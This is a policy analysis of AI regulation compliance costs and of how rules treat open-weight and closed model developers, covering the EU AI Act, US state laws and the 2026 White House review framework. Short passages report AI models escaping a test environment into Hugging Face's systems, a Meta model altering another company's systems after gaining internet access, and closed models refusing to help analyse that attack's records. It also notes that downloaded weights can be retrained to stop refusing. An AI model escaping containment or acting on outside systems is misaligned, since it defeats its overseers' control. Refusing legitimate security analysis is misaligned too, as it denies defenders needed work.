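The 2021 CEPS figure was for one hypothetical high-risk product whose maker was not already doing any of the required work. A headline on the EU pages of DataGuidance, a legal information service, soon presented it as 17% of "total AI investment costs", and Mueller also applied it to all AI spending. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on how companies might avoid the AI Act, stayed closer to the original, giving an overhead of up to 17% on the development costs of affected systems.

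In January 2026 an opinion column in Fortune attributed the figure to "industry estimates" and used it to argue against the patchwork of American state AI laws. The figure came from researchers working for the European Commission, who estimated the cost of a draft European law without considering any American state rule or observing any firm's spending. The column is right, though, that the figure treats compliance as a cost that grows with the size of the firm and so misses the disadvantage small firms face.

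### What PerceptIn paid

The same column opens with PerceptIn, a start-up that made small self-driving vehicles. It reports that the company budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations and paid more than $344,000 per deployment project, but the original account describes something different.

Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, wrote about the company from the inside, as its chief operating officer and chief executive. A shorter version appeared in a Harvard student publication as Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. They describe three projects, none of them in the United States:

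- In China, where no testing standard existed, PerceptIn spent $25,000 a month simulating real-world conditions to convince the authorities that its vehicles were safe, or $300,000 over a year.
- In a European city, officials asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 days of staff time and $10,000, but the work took 400 days and cost $200,000.
- In Japan, the company spent two years and $500,000 on promotion and preparation to win the government's confidence.

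The $10,000 budget was for the European project, so the fair comparison is with $200,000, which is still twenty times the budget, rather than with $344,000, the average cost across projects. Wu and Liu also compared the $344,000 with average research and development costs of $150,000 per project. They contrasted that ratio with the EU estimate, which they misquoted as 17.6%.

All of this spending predates the AI Act, and it paid for getting vehicles onto public roads. *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two executives, describes the process as applying for a self-driving test permit. A company that sells software for sorting CVs would need nothing similar. Some of the simulation work was probably necessary to build a safe vehicle anyway, and Wu and Liu say that marketing isn't normally a compliance cost.

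The European project illustrates a risk that the forecasts miss. Wu and Liu say that every answer from their engineers led to another round of questions, because the officials had no standard procedure. A company certifying an AI product could have the same experience if its certifier has no settled way to test the product. Experts warned the CEPS researchers about this.

Fortune also reports that a rise in fixed compliance costs cut a start-up's profit margin from 13% to −7%, and attributes this finding to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers". The figures come from an invented example in Wu and Liu's paper, in which fixed compliance costs triple from $200,000 to $600,000 at a start-up with $2 million in revenue. The example's arithmetic is correct.

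### Costs that firms have actually reported

Companies may already be spending money to prepare for the high-risk rules, but no one has yet had to comply with them in full. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. This is close to the 2021 estimate, and both are predictions.

Interviews with small firms suggest why the actual costs of AI rules will be hard to measure. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs’ perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 digital firms in 12 EU countries between April and July 2026. Their AI subscriptions were usually cheap, but testing, data preparation, training, security and checking the output added to the cost. The AI Act requires much of the same work from makers of high-risk systems, so a firm would struggle to say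 how much of the expense was due to the law. Company accounts won't resolve this either because, as Wu and Liu point out, companies needn't report compliance costs separately unless those costs are large enough to matter to investors, and engineers' time is usually recorded as research and development.

Estimates of what a law costs small firms can remain far apart even after it takes effect, as with those Renda and colleagues collected for Europe's privacy law. A 2013 forecast put the cost for an average small or medium-sized firm at €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and another 18% had spent more. DataGrail, which sells privacy software and so had an interest in a high number, reported that 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent over $100,000. Surveys also differ in which firms answer and what they count.

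### American estimates and a test of language models

Official American estimates are lower, mainly because the duties are narrower. Rinehart (2025) reviewed them for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of regulations proposed under its privacy law. One would require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. The economists estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Another would require businesses to tell consumers about automated decisions and let them opt out. The economists estimated that this would take 240 to 360 hours of programming and cost $21,874 to $32,810. They expected costs in later years to be 15% to 30% of first-year costs.

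Rinehart objects that small businesses often have to hire outsiders. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, the risk assessment would cost $17,760. The criticism is fair and applies equally to the €32 wage in the CEPS study.

Rinehart's totals for the whole state seem to be ten times too high. The official estimate for risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year. Over ten years that comes to $765 million before discounting, but Rinehart gives a discounted value of $4 billion to $7 billion. The totals for automated decisions have the same problem, but it doesn't affect the estimates per business.

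Rinehart then tried a new method, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to take the role of a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply. The test also covered a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed under President Biden for developers of advanced models.

| First-year hours | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
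| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal model reporting | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate compliance costs. The first-year results only partly support this, since ChatGPT's estimates were often below the official ones. All three models did predict much higher costs in later years for the California rules, but their agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same text, including industry complaints about red tape. Nobody had measured the actual hours, so the test can't show whether the models or the officials were closer, and repeating it with newer models wouldn't solve this. A better test would be to have models estimate the cost of an older rule for which good records exist.

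Official estimates contain large errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### The cost of duties on models

The closest thing to an official estimate in Rinehart's review of what duties on model developers would cost is the one for the federal reporting rule. The rule would have required quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. The Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. That is about 333 hours per company if there are 15, or 1,000 if there are only five. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

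Industry groups called the estimate far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but the firm is unlikely to have expertise on frontier models. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $34,000, and Claude's figure of 1,140 hours would come to about $115,000. Either sum would be negligible for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for most duties in the state frontier laws.

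However, reporting is probably cheap compared with testing, security and Illinois's yearly audit. Rinehart's review came out before California and New York enacted their laws and the EU published its code. The CEPS, Mueller and Intellera estimates cover only high-risk products because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the British government, examined hypothetical options such as a central AI regulator. None of these works gives a usable figure for what a developer spends to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the code.

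Official fiscal analyses of state bills are a poor substitute for estimates of firms' costs, because they are mainly meant to estimate what a bill will cost the government. For example, they can include the cost of paying state employees to receive incident reports, but not the cost to a firm of having its engineers write them.

A small developer of general-purpose models in the EU mostly has to produce documentation. If this took as long as the record-keeping and user-information tasks in the CEPS study, about 150 hours, it would cost just under €5,000 at that study's wage and about €19,000 at Rinehart's consultant rate. These figures are rough, because describing how a model was trained differs from writing a product manual, and they leave out the copyright policy. The studies provide no comparable basis for estimating the cost of testing, security and delayed releases, which probably make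 up most of the cost at the frontier.

### The estimates on one basis

The table applies each estimate to a firm with €5 million in yearly revenue and one regulated product, in its first year. It converts dollars at the CEPS study's rate of €0.85 to the dollar. The Intellera row keeps software and certification costs the same but reduces compliance work in line with the firm's research spending. The rows for a quality management system leave out the €29,277 for the five basic duties, which a company setting up that system would also have to pay.

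| Estimate | Who paid for or produced it | What it prices | First-year cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's economists, in Rinehart | State of California | Risk assessment and automated-decision rules | €24,000–€34,000 | 0.5–0.7% |
| Renda and colleagues, one product | European Commission | Five basic duties plus outside examination | Up to €52,000 | 1.0% |
| Wu and Liu, European project | PerceptIn's executives | Approval for self-driving vehicles; reported spending | €170,000 | 3.4% |
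| Pellegrino and colleagues, preferred method | Intellera | Software, compliance work and certification, without set-up | €193,000 | 3.9% |
| Renda and colleagues, 50 employees | European Commission | New quality management system and certification | €216,000–€319,000 | 4.3–6.4% |
| Mueller | Center for Data Innovation; no funder named | The same, using the upper figure for 100 employees | Up to €400,000 | 8.0% |

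## Open-weight developers are not all small developers

The cost estimates above do not depend on whether a firm publishes its weights. The most popular open-weight models come from very large companies, although public debate often treats "open" as if it meant "small". *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, counts 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and 476 million of Meta's Llama by March 2026. In February alone, Qwen had 154 million downloads, more than twice as many as eight other leading open developers combined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that public download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, are imprecise, but error is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

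### Four kinds of developer

| | Publishes weights | Keeps weights closed |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Alibaba (Qwen); Moonshot AI (Kimi; valuation above $20 billion); Nvidia (Nemotron; lives on chip sales); Meta (Llama); OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma | Anthropic (Claude); OpenAI's main GPT models; Google's Gemini |
| Small | Allen Institute for AI (OLMo; funded by a foundation linked to Paul Allen); EleutherAI (Pythia; non-profit); Arcee AI (Trinity); Nous Research (Hermes) | Inception (Mercury) |

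The term "start-up" is a poor guide to a developer's resources. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up whose backers include Alibaba, raised $2 billion in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

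Whether a company counts as small can also depend on which financial measure is used. Investors value Moonshot at $20 billion, but its sales had only passed a yearly rate of $100 million by April, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). That is well below the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws, so Moonshot could count as small under those laws.

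Companies also move between open and closed releases. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but keeps the weights of some of its strongest ones private. Meta made few open releases in the year before *The ATOM Report*. OpenAI's main business is closed models, but more people have adopted its open gpt-oss models than those of Mistral, a long-established French open developer.

Open-weight models are not always free for everyone. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot could use these agreements to recover compliance costs from hosting companies.

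The Allen Institute's position is less secure. According to *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, an essay by the investment firm Heavybit, Microsoft hired three of the institute's senior people in March 2026, and the foundation that funds the institute is shifting its focus from frontier open models to applied AI.

### Costs that come from size and costs that come from openness

A small developer struggles with fixed costs such as legal advice and audit fees. These costs take the same share of its revenue whether or not it publishes its model's weights, so Arcee and Inception would have much the same problem.

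Some duties depend on the developer still controlling the model after release, which is a problem for open-weight developers of any size. A closed developer can monitor its servers for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded. Nvidia has far more money than EleutherAI but is no better able to recall a published model. Its money does help before release, when it can pay for more tests, or keep a model closed if it has doubts about it and rely on other income.

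Relief for small developers does little to solve the problems of releasing open weights, and vice versa. An exemption for firms with low revenue helps Arcee and Inception but not Nvidia, while one for open weights helps Nvidia and Alibaba but not Inception. A small open-weight developer may need both kinds of relief, since a grant for legal fees would not help it monitor how its model is used on other people's computers.

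A California law on ordinary software shows how an exemption for openness differs from one for small companies. The law, passed in 2025, requires providers of operating systems to ask users' ages when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, come from volunteers and have no central accounts. Legislators then excluded anyone who distributes a system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it (Slater 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). Because the exclusion depends on the licence, it covers rich distributors as well as poor ones, while a small company with a closed operating system still has to comply. Slater thinks a developer's duties should reflect what it knows and controls.

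### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website coding, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

In response, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Press reports suggested that the administration might ban Chinese models altogether, though a White House official called this "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

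Small firms objected first. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 start-ups, wrote to President Trump asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. One member, the founder Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic.

Nvidia and Microsoft led the better-known letter, which came two days later. The first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Dell as well as small firms such as Arcee. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, EleutherAI and Nous Research, but not Anthropic.

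The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They argued that open weights spare start-ups and universities the cost of training a model, increase competition, and let outsiders find and repair weaknesses. They accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying. The published list of signatories includes no university, although the signatories named universities among those who benefit.

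The letter's argument is about small users, but the group behind it includes some very large sellers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that the big closed developers are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so open models could become a more important source of customers for Nvidia. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure on prices.

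OpenAI fits this pattern less well. It signed within days of Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which described the two companies jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer. OpenAI had already been required to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

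Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban would shield American companies from competition, he acknowledged, but would do little about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

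- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- action against large-scale distillation
- compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei declined to endorse the letter's safety argument. He thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a defence can take years to build.

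### Two sets of accusations

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, warned on 17 July of "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that shape rules to suit themselves. About a week later, he said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks also argued that calling Chinese models stolen property would frighten off the Americans who build on them. His examples were two well-funded start-ups, Thinking Machines and the coding software maker Cursor, both of which had further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

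The technology blog Techdirt (2026) made a more detailed case against Amodei's proposals. It argued that compulsory testing can become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, and that action against distillation would simply block cheaper competitors. These arguments are independent, because the first is about what small firms can pay and the second is about what a large firm wants.

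Amodei spoke favourably of proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing. Most small developers would then have nothing to pay. But the exemption depends on the model's capability rather than the developer's size, so a small firm that built a very capable model would face the same tests as Google. Techdirt's concern is reasonable for that firm, and neither side estimated what its tests would cost.

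Techdirt asks why Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation if tests would catch a dangerous model however its developer made it. Amodei answers that distillation lets China build better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. He is worried about the military and police power of an authoritarian state, which a test for misuse would not address. That explains why he wants both measures, but Anthropic would still benefit commercially from the crackdown. Anthropic would have to take the safety tests itself, whereas a crackdown on distillation would mainly raise its rivals' costs, much as in Salop and Scheffman's theory.

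These rivals include Moonshot and Alibaba. Even if Sacks and Techdirt are right about Anthropic's motives, the immediate losers would be large open-weight developers. Small firms would lose only if they depend on what those developers release.

### How far start-ups and academics depend on large releasers

There is a good argument that rules on large open-weight developers also raise costs for start-ups and university groups. Few of these groups can afford to train a capable model, so they download one. If a rule makes publishing more expensive, a large company that earns little from each download may publish later, publish less, or keep its best model closed. A start-up then has to use a weaker model or pay for a closed one, even if the law exempts it from every duty. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes this argument about restrictions on Chinese models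 and predicts that American start-ups would bear most of the cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) extends the argument to poorer countries, citing research that only 30 countries had public cloud centres offering the graphics processors that AI needs.

Academics depend on open weights most clearly when they study the models themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers whose methods required access to weights. Nearly 90% had authors at academic institutions and about half had authors at companies. Because CSET selected only papers that needed weights, the sample doesn't show what share of all AI research would stop without access to weights.

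*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight. But language models were only about a quarter of that total, and vision models were more common. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found an open-weight share of 44% in 2026 among papers that use a single family of language models. Chinese models drove the recent growth, while use of Llama and Mistral fell.

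Dunivin's figures also help estimate how a ban on Chinese models would affect research elsewhere. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Another 18.5% of the second group used other open-weight models. If American papers resemble the second group, a ban would directly affect about one in eleven. That is fewer than one might expect from the public debate, though those papers could include work that no closed model can replace. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

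Software engineering researchers more often combine open and closed models than use open models alone. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that 25.0% of recent language-model papers written entirely at American institutions used only open models, and 40.3% used both kinds.

Commercial developers use open models widely but rarely exclusively. In a worldwide survey that SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. At small businesses, 53% of open-model users and 54% of closed-model users had them in live products. At large enterprises, the figures were 57% and 73%, so small firms seem to rely more on open models, relative to closed ones, than large firms do. However, in *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the venture capital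 firm Amplify Partners, 45% of respondents used open-weight models and over 90% of those also used closed ones, so fewer than 5% of respondents relied on open models alone.

A firm that uses both may still depend on the open model for most of its work. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, open-weight models handled about 11% of the text in April 2026 and 62% by 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). One service's traffic may reflect a few heavy users, but most of the increase came after the May survey, which therefore probably understates current use.

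The figures suggest that most start-ups could switch to a closed model if they had to, but they would pay more. Whether hundreds of them would fail, as Doshi predicted, depends on their profit margins, which none of these surveys measured.

Some uses of open models have no paid substitute. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, closed frontier models refused on security grounds, and the company used open models that it could run itself.

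The size of the loss also depends on the kind of rule. A ban on using Chinese models would take away models that American firms already have. A testing duty on new models would leave existing weights in place, so a start-up could keep using last year's Qwen while it waited for the next version. An academic repeating an old experiment might not notice the delay. American regulators can't directly stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing, so an American testing rule would affect its releases only if Moonshot chose to comply or the government restricted their use.

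No study cited here measures how many open releases compliance costs have delayed or prevented. If the effect is large, an exemption for small developers will not prevent it, because the release decisions that matter to start-ups are made by Alibaba, Nvidia and a few other large companies. Protecting small users would then mean making it cheaper for those companies to release open models, even though they can afford the legal costs.

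## Duties that are hard to meet once weights are public

An open-weight developer can't control downloaded copies of its model, so it can't perform some of the duties that apply after release. Duties that apply before release cost it roughly as much as they cost a closed developer.

### What each kind of developer can do

An open-weight developer can run any test it likes before releasing the weights, but it has more to test than a closed developer does. A closed developer can test the product its customers will use, including the filters around the model. People who download weights can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a realistic test has to cover altered versions too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training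 when they adapt it to their own data, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

Documentation is the easiest duty for an open-weight developer, which often publishes much of the material anyway.

Monitoring for misuse is harder when anyone can download the weights. A closed developer can log requests to its servers, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. An open-weight developer can do the same on any hosting service it runs, but a user it bans can download the weights and keep using the model. Its licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that this gives much protection, citing reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited it.

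Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, so a developer can publish one alongside a model's weights but can't make anyone run it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, notes that most closed models sold through an online interface come with some filtering, while companies that build on open models have to add their own. The available tools overlap and often don't work together, which adds to development time. The cost of filtering an open model therefore falls largely on the start-up that uses it.

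If a closed developer finds a fault, it can replace the model for every customer at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but the faulty one stays on other people's computers. Some users prefer this because nobody can change the model in their product or experiment without warning.

Developers can report only the incidents they know about. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with no logs may never have anything to report. Such a developer would spend very little on compliance, but the regulator would learn little about incidents involving its model.

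| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer, before publication | Open-weight developer, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Tests the finished product and can repeat the tests | Can test fully, but should include versions without safeguards | Can test new attacks, but only to inform the next version |
| Document it | Writes and updates the documents | Can do this fully | Can update them, but users may not notice |
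| Monitor use | Logs requests on its servers | Can monitor trial users | Only on its own hosting service; otherwise relies on public reports |
| Block users | Closes accounts | Can choose who gets early access | Only on its own service; can sue over licence breaches |
| Filter outputs | Runs filters around the model | Can build a filter to publish with it | Each host decides whether to use it |
| Correct faults | Replaces the model for everyone | Can do this fully | Can publish a new version; old copies remain |
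| Withdraw or shut down | Stops serving the model | Can cancel the release | Can remove its own downloads and hosted copies |
| Report incidents | Uses logs and customer complaints | Can report incidents in testing | Can report only what others tell it or it finds in public |

### California's shutdown clause

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to have a way to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a covered model.

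An essay in support of the bill, *SB 1047*, explains that the original wording of the shutdown duty was incompatible with open models, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Legislators then limited the duty to computers and storage devices in the developer's "custody, control, or possession". Meta would have needed a way to stop a covered Llama model on its own servers, but not on anyone else's. Someone who modified the model would have taken on their own duties only after spending $10 million on the changes. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports likewise covered modified versions only if they were within the developer's control.

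The change made the shutdown duty possible to perform, but it left out the copies that a criminal would be most likely to use. Other parts of the bill still applied to those copies indirectly, because a developer would have had to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing it. Much of the legal risk for a developer planning to publish weights would therefore have come from the decision to publish.

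The idea returned in Congress on 23 July 2026, when two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). According to The Next Web, the bill covers firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, and a firm without a kill switch could face fines of up to $2 million a day.

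Small developers would mostly fall below these thresholds, but large open-weight developers would face the same question that California had to settle, which is whether the duty covers only the copies on a developer's own machines or every copy. Nvidia could comply with the narrower duty, but no developer could comply with the broader one after publishing the weights, so it would work as a ban on publishing the most powerful models.

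### The European exemption

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with details of the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

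To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires such an agreement from larger hosting companies, so it would probably fail. Qiu and colleagues note that the Act also denies the exemption to open-source products that the provider monetises. A non-profit such as the Allen Institute can meet these conditions more easily than a start-up that needs to earn money from its model.

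The saving is modest. The earlier rough estimate of a small developer's documentation costs was €5,000 to €19,000, and a developer that already publishes a detailed technical report would save less.

The exemption spares open developers some paperwork that they could have done, but it does not fully cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models must prepare all the documentation even if the model is fully open. They also have the same expensive testing, risk, incident and security duties as providers of closed models of that kind, some of which open developers can only partly perform. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but an open-weight provider could obey only by removing its own downloads and hosted copies.

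The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this. It applies to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues report that it recognises that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release. It encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that use the model. It also lists initially withholding the weights as one possible way to reduce risk.

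The code's security measures stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. A strong open release can therefore reduce security costs for developers of weaker closed models.

### The American exemption of August 2026

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the framework for the voluntary pre-release reviews that President Trump had ordered in June. It did not publish the document, so the public accounts come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it defines neither condition clearly. A clause bars interpreting the framework as a restriction on open models after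 release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) also reports the exemption, citing three other people familiar with the policy.

A company with a covered model would share it for a 30-day review before release. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. An open-weight developer avoids these requirements for now. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that American open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

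An exemption from a voluntary scheme matters mainly if companies can't freely refuse to take part. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they can't, because the government had already used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had cleared a broad release. A delay of about 12 days is no great burden for OpenAI, but a company can't know in advance how long its own delay will last.

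Fortune (2026) reports that some observers expect the exemption to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, though Meta and Nvidia can use it too. A small closed developer such as Inception can't use the exemption but probably doesn't need it, because Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Fortune also found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They might have good reason to, since a bank choosing a supplier could prefer a model that the government has tested.

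The exemption can also treat two versions of one model differently. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this plan is no reason to test the new version less thoroughly.

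Chinese models also remain outside the framework because it relies on the cooperation of American developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The exemption may already have narrowed. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include frontier open models in its framework. Two months later the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

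### Would developers open their models to escape the rules?

An exemption for open models gives closed developers a reason to publish their weights. Qiu and colleagues built an economic model to find out when that reason is strong enough to make them do so. In it, a *generalist* builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (unreleased or fully closed) to 1 (fully open, with no restrictions on use). A *specialist* then adapts the AI model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Greater openness lowers the specialist's cost of improving the AI model but reduces the generalist's share of the revenue.

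A regulator sets a threshold *θ* on the same scale. If the generalist's model is less open than *θ*, the generalist pays a penalty *p*, which stands for the cost of the duties that open models escape. It keeps the model closed if

*p* < *θ* × [(*d* − *e* − *c*) × *A* + *B*].

*B* is the model's performance when the generalist finishes it, and *A* is its performance after the specialist improves it. *A* also equals the revenue they share. The generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model is *d*, which it weighs against two benefits of opening the model, a gain in reputation, *e*, and a saving on hosting, *c*, both per unit of performance. The final *B* is the work of documenting and preparing an open release, which Qiu and colleagues assume is greater for a more capable model.

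Suppose *θ* is 0.2, the generalist's share is half, *e* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01. For a model with *B* = 1, the specialist's improvements raise performance to about 1.06, and the penalty has to reach about 0.27 before the generalist opens the model. With *B* = 5, the penalty has to reach about 1.34. Both penalties are just over a quarter of the shared revenue. That fraction depends on the revenue share and the threshold, which are invented for this example.

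If the penalty is high enough, the generalist opens the model only as far as the threshold requires. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the generalist withdraws from the market. Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen rule can leave both players better off when the model is weak, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. When the model is strong, a rule can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist.

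The existing exemptions will probably persuade few developers to publish a model they would otherwise have kept closed. The European exemption from some documentation saves thousands of euros, far less than a successful closed model earns, and the most capable models don't qualify for it. Avoiding a 30-day American review is worth more, but a company like Anthropic would lose far more than that by giving its weights away. The exemptions mainly reward developers that had other reasons to publish, though they may persuade a company such as Meta, which releases both open and closed models, to publish a model.

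The economic model has no competing generalists and leaves out the harm a released AI model might do. It can help predict whether a rule will produce more open models, but it can't show whether a particular AI model should be open.

### Control or caution

Slater thinks people's duties should depend on what they know and control. He would still give open developers some duties, but he opposes making them police what other people do with their work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, follows similar reasoning. It exempts most free software supplied outside commercial activity and gives lighter duties to certain organisations that look after open-source projects. Applied to AI, Slater's principle would require the developer to test and document a model, and whoever runs it to filter and monitor its use.

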